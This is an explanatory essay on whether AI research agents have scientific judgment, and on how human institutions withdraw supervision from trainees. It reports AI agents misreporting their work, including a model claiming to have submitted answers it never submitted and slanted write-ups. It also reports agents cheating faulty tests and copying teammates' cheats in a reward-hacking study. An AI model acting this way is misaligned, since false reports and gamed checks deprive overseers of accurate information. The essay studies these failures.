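The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the true values and needed no model to grade the answers. Each range's score was its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale, and lower scores were better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

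When the simulator left out some of the real physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94%. The figure was 62% for Claude Opus 5.5 and between 20% and 56% for the other six models. A wrong simulator could still fit the data well. In one example with a glued joint, the best fit looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low. The only clue was that the small remaining errors formed a pattern and were up to 25 times larger than the noise.

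Identifying the missing physics and coping with it were separate skills. Opus 5.5 identified it in 35% of these runs, but in those runs its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra identified it in 66%, and in the runs where it didn't, its ranges still contained the true value 82% of the time. It did this by designing experiments in which the missing physics had little effect. For example, if a material's conductivity changes as it warms, gentle heating keeps the change small. Astra ran low-power experiments in 70% of the runs, compared with 8% for Opus 5.5.

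Opus 5.5 sometimes produced evidence for the right answer but reported a wrong one. In a practice task, two of its fits pointed to a conductivity of 0.71 for a plate that had barely warmed. The true value was 0.70, but Opus 5.5 reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75.

Telling the weaker Claude models to widen their ranges in case the simulator was wrong made no difference, but letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer did. When it wrote about 13 times as much, its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time, so its usual score reflects how long it reasons by default as well as its ability. At its highest setting, it reached the study's text limit in 33 of 198 runs without submitting an answer, and in 16 of those runs it said that it had submitted one.

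In *Import AI 482*, Clark takes the study as a sign that powerful models are becoming careful in the way real scientists are. This fairly describes Astra and Fable 5.2 on this task. But the study covers only one type of measurement, and asking for a 95% range prompts an agent to think about what might be wrong. No people took the test, so nobody knows how a careful physicist would have scored.

Agents do much worse when nothing prompts them to look for anomalies. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated worlds with altered physics, where heavier objects might fall more slowly, for example. The models could move objects and build tools, but had no research task and no hint about the altered laws. Astra's discovery rate was 16.7%, and the other 11 models discovered nothing. The logs contain anomalies that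 the models never investigated. This is a harsh test, because an agent without an assignment has little reason to pursue an oddity. But it is closer to Shechtman's situation, because he found a crystal that was thought to be impossible without looking for one.

### Why the rates differ so much

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in their shadow evaluations, whereas Fei's judge recorded exaggerated or selective reporting in 86 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs. Opus 4.8 also wrote both shadow papers, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Chance is a poor explanation too, because if both studies meant the same thing by misreporting, an 86% rate would produce two clean runs only about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14).

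Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresented results, while Fei's judge counted even a slanted headline. For example, when the tables agent claimed that no detector could exist, Kirgis's team treated this as bad reasoning that was honestly reported, but Fei's judge could have recorded it as a conclusion that the method didn't support.

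The shadow agents also had days to work and toned down their claims after repeated AI reviews, whereas Fei's agents had hours and mostly wrote one review at the end. Opus 4.8 may well overstate its claims in a first draft and tone them down when a reviewer objects.

Differences between models matter more when comparing AutoResearchEval with the simulator study. No agent in AutoResearchEval used Astra or Fable 5.2, the two models that coped well with missing physics in the simulator study. The newest models might also correct more of the flaws they find in their own reports, but the simulator study can't show this because it scored measurements, not write-ups.

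Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight used Claude Code. The agents also received the same instructions for the open-ended tasks, so a weakness they all share could come from those instructions as easily as from the models.

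Weston and colleagues score each answer by whether its range contains the true value, which avoids most arguments about judges. But this score can't distinguish an agent that missed the fault from one that saw it and carried on. To find out which agents had identified the missing physics, Weston and colleagues also relied on models. These read 1,684 written conclusions and agreed on 98% of them, but no person checked their verdicts.

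AutoResearchEval also lacks a human rate for comparison. In Jones's largely invented story, a whole laboratory recognised a bad analysis and let it through, so people can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. Fei and colleagues could run their judge on the code, data and drafts behind 100 papers by human researchers, with the same quota of problems to find. If it recorded uncorrected flaws in 70% of them, the agents' 82.5% would reflect the judge more than the agents.

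## Can the missing judgment be trained into models or replaced by outside checks?

An agent that finds its baseline broken and reports the comparison anyway may need better training, or only software that rejects the report. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that more training of the current kind won't be enough for the natural sciences, where an experiment can take months and its result still needs interpreting. They make an exception for mathematics, because a proof checker can find a mistake within seconds.

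### Why text may not be enough

Journals mostly publish conclusions and positive results, which leaves out much of what researchers know. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, materials that carry ions inside a battery. People who make them know which published recipes leave unwanted compounds in the product, and which families of materials several laboratories have tried and quietly dropped. A model that learns from papers misses most of this, and its training data contain few examples of someone giving up a hypothesis. Under Collins's stricter definition, people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction, so no amount of reading would supply it.

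Bisht and colleagues also expect training to pull models towards consensus. The literature already favours accepted ideas, so they think a model trained on it would probably have dismissed Shechtman's supposedly impossible crystal. Preference training adds to the effect by making a model more likely to give the kind of answer people choose when they compare its outputs. If raters prefer familiar ideas, unusual hypotheses become rarer.

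Bisht and colleagues looked for this effect by asking 12 models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend each of 102 papers in materials science and biology. They used a measure that discounts similar answers. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 for ten from ten different models. In biology, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

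The models converge, but the experiment doesn't show why, because it compared finished models only with one another, not with people or with versions from before preference training. Ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also suggest similar follow-ups.

### Which parts of the argument hold

Evidence cited by Bisht and colleagues suggests that some of the missing knowledge is merely unpublished. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses from laboratory records, and it chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did. Checkhov's lessons were similarly recorded in the Moscow notebooks.

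Knowledge that nobody can put into words is a harder case. But models learn from examples as well as from stated rules, and Polanyi thought apprentices learn from examples too. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much examples add. They collected 2.8 million texts with people's verdicts on them, including papers submitted to ICLR. One model was given only each text's scores on explicit criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable baselines. Another was also given the text and learned directly from past verdicts.

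They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the learnable preference that the criteria capture is:

(AUC with criteria only − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For example, if the full model scored 0.70 and the criteria scored 0.62, the share would be 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The actual share was 61% for paper acceptance and 58% for citations. When the two models favoured different papers, the full model picked the better-cited paper 4.4 times as often as the other model did.

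A small model therefore picked up something about reviewers' preferences that an extensive search for criteria had missed. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that this is tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and some of what the model learned may be how to recognize clear writing. It learned what reviewers approve of, including any mistakes they habitually let through. And it learned only from finished texts, so it could not have picked up hands-on knowledge such as how much grease to put on a thread.

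Agents now also record their own failures, because their logs contain the ideas they tried and dropped. Bisht and colleagues would like a public register of AI-generated hypotheses, partly so that later models can learn from the failures. But these records need careful interpretation. A later model that took Claude Fable 5.1's log at face value would learn that SDPO doesn't work. Agents that only run code also can't supply records of failed syntheses.

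Finally, models have learned skills that experts thought were far off. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power ω, and in November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, and had not expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. That a model reached a conclusion much of the field considered false is strong evidence against the claim that training on the literature confines a model to consensus, but the result comes from the one subject that Bisht and colleagues exempted.

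### Learning from recorded decisions

If papers leave out the decisions behind them, a model might learn from a source that records them. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, used programmers' logs of changes to their code. They found usable logs for 599 of about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model condensed these into 13,271 decisions, such as replacing a method or adding an experiment. The original researchers later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%.

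Gong and colleagues then showed a model the first one, two or three decisions of an unfamiliar project and had it predict the next. A second model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by how closely it matched the researchers' actual decision, both in which part of the project changed and in how it changed. In some conditions, the predicting model also received general advice that Claude Opus 5 had drawn from other projects.

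| Advice given to the model | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Drawn from finished papers | 1.33 |
| Drawn from decision histories in scrambled order | 1.35 |
| Drawn from decision histories in the right order | 1.62 |

The histories helped but the finished papers did not help at all, which supports the argument that papers omit something important and suggests that the omission can be fixed. One lesson in the histories was to build a small problem that isolates the cause when several could explain a result. With such advice, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to find out which component was at fault before trying a fix.

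Gong and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the histories. It first learned to reproduce the researchers' next decisions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed several decisions, the judge scored them, and training made high-scoring ones more likely. This second stage raised the model's score from 1.20 to 1.51.

These scores measure resemblance to human decisions, not quality, so a model could raise its score by copying people's mistakes. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models anticipate the research that a community later publishes, gives the same warning. Yet experts who didn't know the origin of the work judged AI proposals that matched no human paper to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that matched no AI proposal, so departing from what people did was apparently not a sign of better judgment there.

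Another limitation of the histories is that they contain abandoned ideas but no abandoned projects, because every one of them ended in a paper at a leading conference. A model can learn from them to drop a method, but not to tell a student that two years of work can't be saved. Records of harder decisions are still scarce. *SciΠvot* (2026), a collection being released for training as well as research, has 248 turning points from real projects.

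### Choosing experiments with a preference model

A research preference model predicts which of several untried experiments is most worth running. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built theirs from existing language models without training them further. (This is a different Foster from the one who studied biomedical abstracts.) Whenever the agent was about to modify a solution, it wrote 15 alternatives. The preference model was given earlier solutions and their scores, and it compared the alternatives in a knockout tournament. The agent ran only the winner.

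Foster and colleagues tried this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours of processor time for each attempt. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, picking an alternative at random scored 0.684 on average. The preference model raised this to 0.711, and a version that first ran five-minute pilot experiments reached 0.729. Running all 15 alternatives every time, and counting only the best one against the time limit, would have scored 0.748, so the two versions captured about 42% and 70% of the possible gain from better choices. Both guided versions matched the unguided agent's final score after about 15 hours. A guided run beat an unguided one 59% of the time, but the confidence intervals extend almost down to 50%, so the evidence that guidance helps is only just statistically significant.

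A separate test shows that the improvement came much more from experimental evidence than from extra reasoning. By reasoning alone, three leading models picked the more promising of two solutions from earlier runs 65% to 67% of the time. Combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised it to 79%, and four hours raised it to 84%.

Kirgis's agents also relied on small pilot experiments, which led them to dismiss good ideas. By contrast, each of Foster and colleagues' tasks had a score, so a pilot only had to predict which solution would score higher. Even then, pilots became less reliable when they left out parts of the training procedure that mattered to the full run.

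*TIGER* (2026) trains a separate preference model for each of five raters, using their scores for ideas that answer 400 research requests. Each preference model then guides the training of a small model that proposes ideas. But only two of the raters were people. The other three were language models, and much of the taste this method passes on therefore came from them.

### A mentor's questions as computer code

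Bisht and colleagues doubt that better scaffolds can make up for weak judgment. In an analysis they cite, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Most scaffolds, however, only give advice, which an agent can ignore. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program decides whether the agent may move on.

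The agent chooses a question, runs experiments and writes a paper. To finish choosing a question, it must compare at least five candidates, search the literature three times, and state what result would falsify its hypothesis. To finish the experiments, it must report only numbers that appear in the output of code it ran, and correct its statistics for every test it tried. If it fails a condition, the program reports the problem and the agent goes back to work.

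Li and colleagues ran the system with Claude Sonnet 5 on 36 datasets, from seismograms to chest X-rays. The program rejected the agent's work 115 times, and only four runs passed both stages without a rejection.

| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent left an analysis without a significant result in the paper | 51 |
| It left a required field empty | 49 |
| It didn't identify its main finding properly | 9 |
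| Other reasons, including one number that no code had produced | 6 |

Many of these conditions test only whether the agent has filled in an answer. The program can require an estimate of how many informative cases the data contain, but it can't check whether the estimate is sensible. One run also ended in a manuscript even though it never passed the experiment check.

The most frequent rejection is also worrying because a reader may never learn that the original hypothesis failed. Under its instructions, the agent moves any failed analysis to the log, even a failed test of its main hypothesis, and "the paper does not mention it". About a fifth of all the analyses, 67 of 332, were left out of the papers this way. The statistical correction still counts them, which makes it harder to pass off a lucky result as significant. But software is enforcing the same publication bias that Bisht and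 colleagues blame for models' ignorance of failure.

Other conditions are closer to good mentoring. An agent that examines raw data must explain any mismatch between the data and the label. In the seismology run, the agent noticed what looked like the start of an earthquake in a recording labelled as noise. It made this the subject of its study and estimated that 163 of the 750 "noise" recordings contained similar signals.

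A program can also verify every number and still miss an important mistake. The energy forecast with the broken neural network would have met Li and colleagues' condition on numbers, because the 22.4% improvement came from real code and correct arithmetic.

### Proofs that nobody has to trust

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which an author states a theorem precisely and writes out its proof in full. A program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether the author is careful, honest or human.

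In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its plus and minus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant by addition and multiplication, and Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for an *n* × *n* matrix must grow at least as fast as:

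exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

Any power of *n* can be written as n^k = exp(k · log n). For every k, (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k · log n, so computing the permanent eventually takes more than n^k operations.

People contributed little to the claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. As with other famous open problems, nobody had to work out that the question was worth pursuing, because complexity theorists had seen it as a step towards P ≠ NP for decades.

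People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant to prove, because Lean can't. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains that if an author omits an assumption or changes a definition, Lean will still accept the proof of the altered statement. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is far less work than reading the proof. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the length of the Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis as 17.4 million lines. Reading it at 50 lines a minute would take 5,800 hours.

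Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true and what else the method can do. OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, and the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards one of the theorems, complained that the paper named earlier work without explaining its relevance. Similar questions remain about the VP ≠ VNP proofs. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Cambridge researcher says that learning how widely the new tools apply will take further study, and an Oxford researcher judges that P versus NP will need new methods.

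### Can agents check one another?

Outside mathematics, the obvious substitute for a human checker is another agent. Agents can be good at detecting a known kind of misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheating submissions.

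Detecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. The agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat (34%) later cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". In a separate experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. A reviewer that catches almost every cheat may also stop the copies, but it will have many more cheats to catch.

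When an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw the cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. So a checker's mistake can spread cheating through a team, and correcting it later only partly stops the copying.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and also that it shows agents a method that works. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, a supervisor could reduce copying by keeping rejected work out of the shared record. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But most agents still cheated after a warning if the record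 showed that the cheat had already been accepted.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The setting here also encouraged cheating to an unusual degree, since honest work could never pass, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments.

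Vaid's reviewer had an easier task than a research supervisor because it had the code and an explicit rule. Reviewing research means finding mistakes that no rule describes, and similar models may overlook the same ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same errors, both will miss 20%. Schwartz found terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed, and Bisht's 12 models produced strikingly similar ideas. A second model is therefore worth having, but a supervisor shouldn't count it as an independent opinion.

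### What a check can replace

A check can replace a judgment when someone can specify in advance what failure looks like and a program can recognise it. In mathematics, such checks can almost fully settle whether the evidence is sufficient. They can settle less in experimental work, but most scaffolds enforce fewer checks than they could. The rewritten Dreamer scored 95% below its published figure, and one line of code comparing the two numbers could have stopped that study before it reached a conclusion. The same line would have caught the failed neural network in the energy forecast.

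However, someone has to know which number to compare, as Schwartz did when he named the standard checks for Claude to run. The formula Claude had copied from the wrong physical system would have passed any test of whether its numbers came from real code. Programmers can keep adding checks for the kinds of error people have already seen, but a new kind of suspicious result will get past them.

Checks can only partly replace the judgment of when to give up. A program like OmniScientist's could have stopped Kirgis's personality agent from cutting its exploration short, but it couldn't have determined which methods deserved the remaining time. Where a task has a score, pilot experiments can help with that decision, as they did for Foster and colleagues.

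Problem choice is the hardest part of a mentor's judgment to replace. OmniScientist's agent has to compare five questions and search the literature before it can proceed, but it could do both even if nobody needed the answer to any of the five.

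## How do human institutions decide when a researcher can work unsupervised?

Universities and funders withdraw supervision over many years, through a series of decisions by different people. Each decision tests only part of what an independent researcher needs, and no exam certifies that a scientist has research judgment.

In an American doctorate, professors first give the student a qualifying exam, mainly to check that the student knows the field well enough to begin a dissertation. A thesis committee, a small group of professors that includes the supervisor, then discusses the plan, reviews progress and judges the finished work. A postdoc usually has more say over what to study, but still depends on someone else's laboratory and money. The clearest step toward independence is the scientist's first grant, for which reviewers who never trained the applicant judge the proposed problem and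 plan. If they approve, the applicant can run the project without a senior scientist's permission.

Grant reviewers assess problem choice and experimental design, but only from written proposals, and in Si's study such assessments were a poor guide to the finished projects. Nobody directly tests whether the applicant would notice a suspicious result. Reviewers can read the applicant's earlier papers, but a supervisor may have caught the mistakes in those.

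### Why good students can struggle with research

*The Transition to Independent Research* (Lovitts, 2008) cites estimates that 15% to 25% of doctoral students who advance to candidacy, the stage after the qualifying examination, never finish. Some presumably leave for reasons unrelated to ability. But professors told Lovitts that they couldn't use marks to predict who would succeed.

In 2005 Lovitts set out a theory of what else students need, drawn from research on creativity. It covers knowledge, thinking styles, personality, motivation and surroundings, but its most useful idea is to divide intelligence into three kinds. Courses and admissions tests reward analytical intelligence. Practical intelligence, as the professors understood it, is the ability to work out the next step without instructions. Creative intelligence is the ability to come up with a good problem.

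Lovitts discussed the transition to independent research with 55 professors at two research universities, who had supervised an average of 15 dissertations each. They remembered most of the students who struggled as bright, often with top marks in every course. One psychology student arrived with an outstanding record and a national fellowship, but couldn't solve practical problems in the laboratory, so other people had to. A biology student did well when told each step, but hated being asked what the next one should be, and dropped out. Another psychology student was so set on designing the perfect experiment that they never ran an imperfect one. By contrast, an economist recalled a student with unremarkable marks who realised that a concept from the economist's course could solve a puzzle the economist hadn't known about, in another branch of economics.

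An engineer explained that research differs from coursework because a course assignment has an answer that can't take very long to find, or nobody would have set it. A researcher can't count on a question having an answer, or on finding it quickly. AI agents have a similar difficulty when no program scores their experiments.

These stories illustrate Lovitts's theory more than they test it. The professors already knew how each student had turned out, and Lovitts sorted their comments into the theory's categories after noticing how well they fitted. Feldon also found that mentors often misjudge their students' skills, which is another reason to treat the stories with caution. Still, they suggest that a supervisor should see how someone handles an unstructured problem before leaving them alone with one.

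### Handing over one task at a time

Medicine withdraws supervision more explicitly. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a specialist in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide which tasks a trainee can do alone, instead of judging the trainee as a whole. An entrustable professional activity, or EPA, is a task, such as managing a patient with vertigo, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown enough competence. The decision to hand over an EPA is called entrustment, and it has five levels.

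| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, and gradually do parts of the task | Carries out the task |
| 2 | Do the whole task | Stays in the room, ready to take over |
| 3 | Do the whole task | Stays within a few minutes' reach and checks all the findings, then only key ones, then none |
| 4 | Do the whole task alone | Hears about it later that day or the next |
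| 5 | Supervise less experienced trainees | Leaves the trainee in charge of them |

One person can be at different levels for different tasks. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes Taiwan's national scheme for training ear, nose and throat doctors. A third-year trainee should be able to treat sinus disease alone (level 4) but still needs a supervisor nearby for airway problems (level 3). By the final year, the expected level is 5 for every task except facial plastic surgery, where it is 4.

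Skill is only one ground for trust. *Does a service provide safe, effective rehabilitation?* also lists integrity, dependability, humility (recognising one's limitations) and agency (taking the initiative in maintaining standards). Humility matters most from level 3 onwards, because a supervisor down the corridor can't help a patient whose doctor doesn't realise anything is wrong. Honesty matters because the supervisor increasingly learns what happened from the trainee's own account. Hospitals can test it by checking a sample of those accounts against the patients and their records.

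Willingness to ask for help is hard to assess. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, a 2026 interview study, supervisors treated overconfidence as a reason to withdraw trust, but they also lost trust in trainees whose questions were too basic. One supervisor hesitated to trust a fourth-year doctor who had asked something a second-year should know. A trainee who notices this may stop asking, which leaves the supervisor with less information about where the trainee needs help.

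Many of these decisions are also less careful than the model suggests. When a patient arrives at three in the morning, someone has to see them. *It does not have to be either or!* reports that supervisors usually decide whom to trust without having observed the trainee's performance in a comprehensive, structured way. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore distinguish such on-the-spot decisions from formal ones, in which a committee certifies a trainee for a task using evidence from many occasions.

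### Are these decisions consistent?

A single supervisor's rating is weak evidence. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 Taiwanese trainees by 448 senior doctors. Differences between the trainees accounted for only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Another 10.8% came from some assessors being stricter than others, and 10.4% from particular assessors favouring or marking down particular trainees. The largest share, 40.1%, was specific to the occasion or unexplained.

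The study measures how far a set of ratings can be relied on with a coefficient called Phi:

Φ = variance between trainees / (variance between trainees + error variance of the average rating)

For one rating, Φ is the trainees' share of the total variance, about 0.27. Ten well-spread ratings raise it to 0.65, and 30 ratings by six assessors, covering six tasks in four settings, raise it to 0.80. The spread matters because repeated ratings by one strict assessor don't average out that assessor's strictness. Φ may overstate the system's reliability, though, because the trainees ranged from beginners to doctors about to qualify and the main analysis didn't adjust for seniority. Assessors could therefore partly tell trainees apart by knowing what year they were in.

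Supervisors' trust in students seems to match the students' measured skill best at the extremes. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, the medical students whom supervisors trusted to work alone mostly had high skill ratings. The match was less clear at the middle levels of trust. Of the students whose supervisors would still double-check everything in their written notes, 41% had documentation skills rated as advanced or nearly so. Checking skilled students this closely errs on the side of safety, but it takes up supervisors' time.

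A trainee's reputation may not greatly influence decisions about supervision. *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* describes an experiment in which 57 doctors rated videos of the same trainee after receiving favourable information, unfavourable information or none. The information had no significant overall effect on how much supervision they thought the trainee needed, but with only 19 doctors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias.

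### Do they predict safe work?

Assessors could agree with one another and still be wrong about who is safe. American hospitals use a related scale, called Milestones, on which level 4 means "ready for unsupervised practice", so researchers can compare ratings from the end of training with what happened afterwards. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, made this comparison for 1,349 doctors in their first year of practice. Doctors rated higher for communication received the best possible overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors rated lower. The difference is real but small, and patients may give a high score to a doctor who has missed a diagnosis.

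Evidence is mixed on whether ratings predict patients' health. Kendrick and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found no link between general surgeons' ratings six months before graduation and deaths or complications within 30 days of their operations. In *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings and Surgeons’ Early Outcomes*, Wirtalla and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to search for patterns across the last four assessments and concluded that the ratings do predict outcomes. A method that searches more combinations is more likely to find real patterns that a simple average hides, but also patterns that won't recur.

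All these doctors had already graduated, so if training programmes hold back the most dangerous trainees, the ratings will seem to predict less than they really do. But programmes don't hold back everyone who falls short. *Longitudinal Reliability of Milestones-Based Learning Trajectories in Family Medicine Residents* followed 3,872 trainees and reports that 26% were below level 4 on at least one skill at graduation. The true share must be higher, because the study also reports that 49% were below level 4 on one skill alone, improving the systems in which doctors work. Only 10% failed to graduate on time, so when supervision ends depends to some extent on the scheduled length of training.

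### Entrusting tasks to AI

Medical educators have begun to apply the model to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose judging an AI tool for each task, such as screening medical school applications, by its ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity here means transparency and honesty, and benevolence means agreement with ethical principles.

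*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI tasks into six levels by how much harm an error would do if nobody caught it. Level 1 covers clerical work such as formatting and summarising. At level 5, an AI system can help a committee decide which students need support if the school has tested the system locally, keeps records of what it did and lets students appeal. Level 0 covers decisions about admissions, grades or progression that an AI system would make alone, which nobody should delegate at present.

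A higher level means something different on each scale. In ten Cate's model, a trainee moves up by demonstrating competence, and at level 4 works unsupervised. In the scale for AI, a higher level means a more consequential task and more safeguards, and a human remains responsible at every level. Patil and colleagues give good reasons for the difference. An AI system doesn't learn from correction as a trainee does, isn't morally accountable for its mistakes, and can get worse without warning after an update. A school therefore has to keep testing the system after deciding to trust it.

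A proposal for hospitals, *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (2026), also considers how easily a doctor can verify the system's output and whether a mistake could be reversed. This seems useful, because a high-stakes answer that someone can check in a minute may be safer to delegate than a less important one that nobody can check. All three publications are proposals, and none reports a trial in which using such a scale prevented errors.

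### When supervision exists only on paper

For *Mentoring and Research Misconduct* (2008), David Wright, Sandra Titus and Jered Cornelison examined how mentors had supervised 45 trainees who committed research misconduct. They read the files of the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations of federally funded health research, on cases closed between 1990 and 2004. According to HealthWorks Collective, 73% of the mentors had not looked at the trainee's raw data, and 62% had not set standards for things like keeping a laboratory notebook. Brainard reports in *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* (2008) that 33 of the trainees were postdocs, so most already had a doctorate.

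The study lacks a comparison group, as the researchers acknowledged. If mentors of honest trainees look at raw data just as rarely, the 73% reflects how laboratories normally work and isn't evidence of what causes misconduct. The files may also omit checks that did take place, since only 18 of the 49 university investigation committees had asked about the mentor's role, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (2008).

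A mentor who reads a trainee's work can still miss errors in it. In one case, the co-authors had the chance to review six versions of a manuscript. None of them noticed the errors in its raw tracings, although some had far more experience with the technique than the trainee.

Wright and colleagues recommend that mentors inspect raw data at regular intervals. The cell biologist Frederick Grinnell told Brainard that this would be expensive and unnecessary, because if mentors regularly discussed the data with trainees, a cheat would have to keep up an ever-changing fiction. Such discussions probably deter most people, though they would not have been enough to deter Jan Hendrik Schön.

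### What Schön's co-authors checked

Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent. Around 2000, he and his colleagues began to report making superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors from organic materials. In 2002 Bell Labs asked five scientists to investigate. After an initial review covering 25 papers and 20 co-authors, they examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*).

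With minor exceptions, Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. No co-author or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. By the time the committee asked for the raw data, Schön had deleted nearly all of it, supposedly because the computer was short of memory. No working devices remained either.

Co-author Christian Kloc grew the crystals and had watched Schön take measurements. Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, said he had asked for extra data and experimental details, but asking for more data is a weak check when the person who supplies it might have invented it. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that the machine that applied a crucial insulating layer was in Schön's old laboratory in Konstanz, Germany, and that Batlogg never went to see it.

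Much of the evidence was in the results themselves. In one graph, two curves that should have come from separate measurements were identical apart from a constant factor of 3.96 and a single point. Another set of results was so precise that it would have taken about 5,000 measurements to produce. Schön admitted replacing part of a third curve with a mathematical function because "a smoother curve would look much better". A sceptical colleague might catch results like these, though the matching curves were easiest to detect with the data files behind the graph.

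The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. It found that they had mostly met their responsibilities, but left open whether Batlogg should have demanded stronger proof of such extraordinary claims. It also found that scientists had never agreed on what co-authors must check. Requiring each author to verify everything would make many collaborations impossible. Kloc, for example, sent crystals to groups around the world and couldn't have watched every measurement.

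### The checks that remain

Independent scientists still face checks from people who don't supervise them. Other laboratories try to build on their results, readers compare their papers, and employers and funders can punish them. In Schön's case, other groups failed to reproduce his results, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed near-identical figures in different papers, and Bell Labs eventually fired him and withdrew six American patent applications. Most of the trainees in Wright's study admitted guilt and accepted bans of up to five years on federal research funding.

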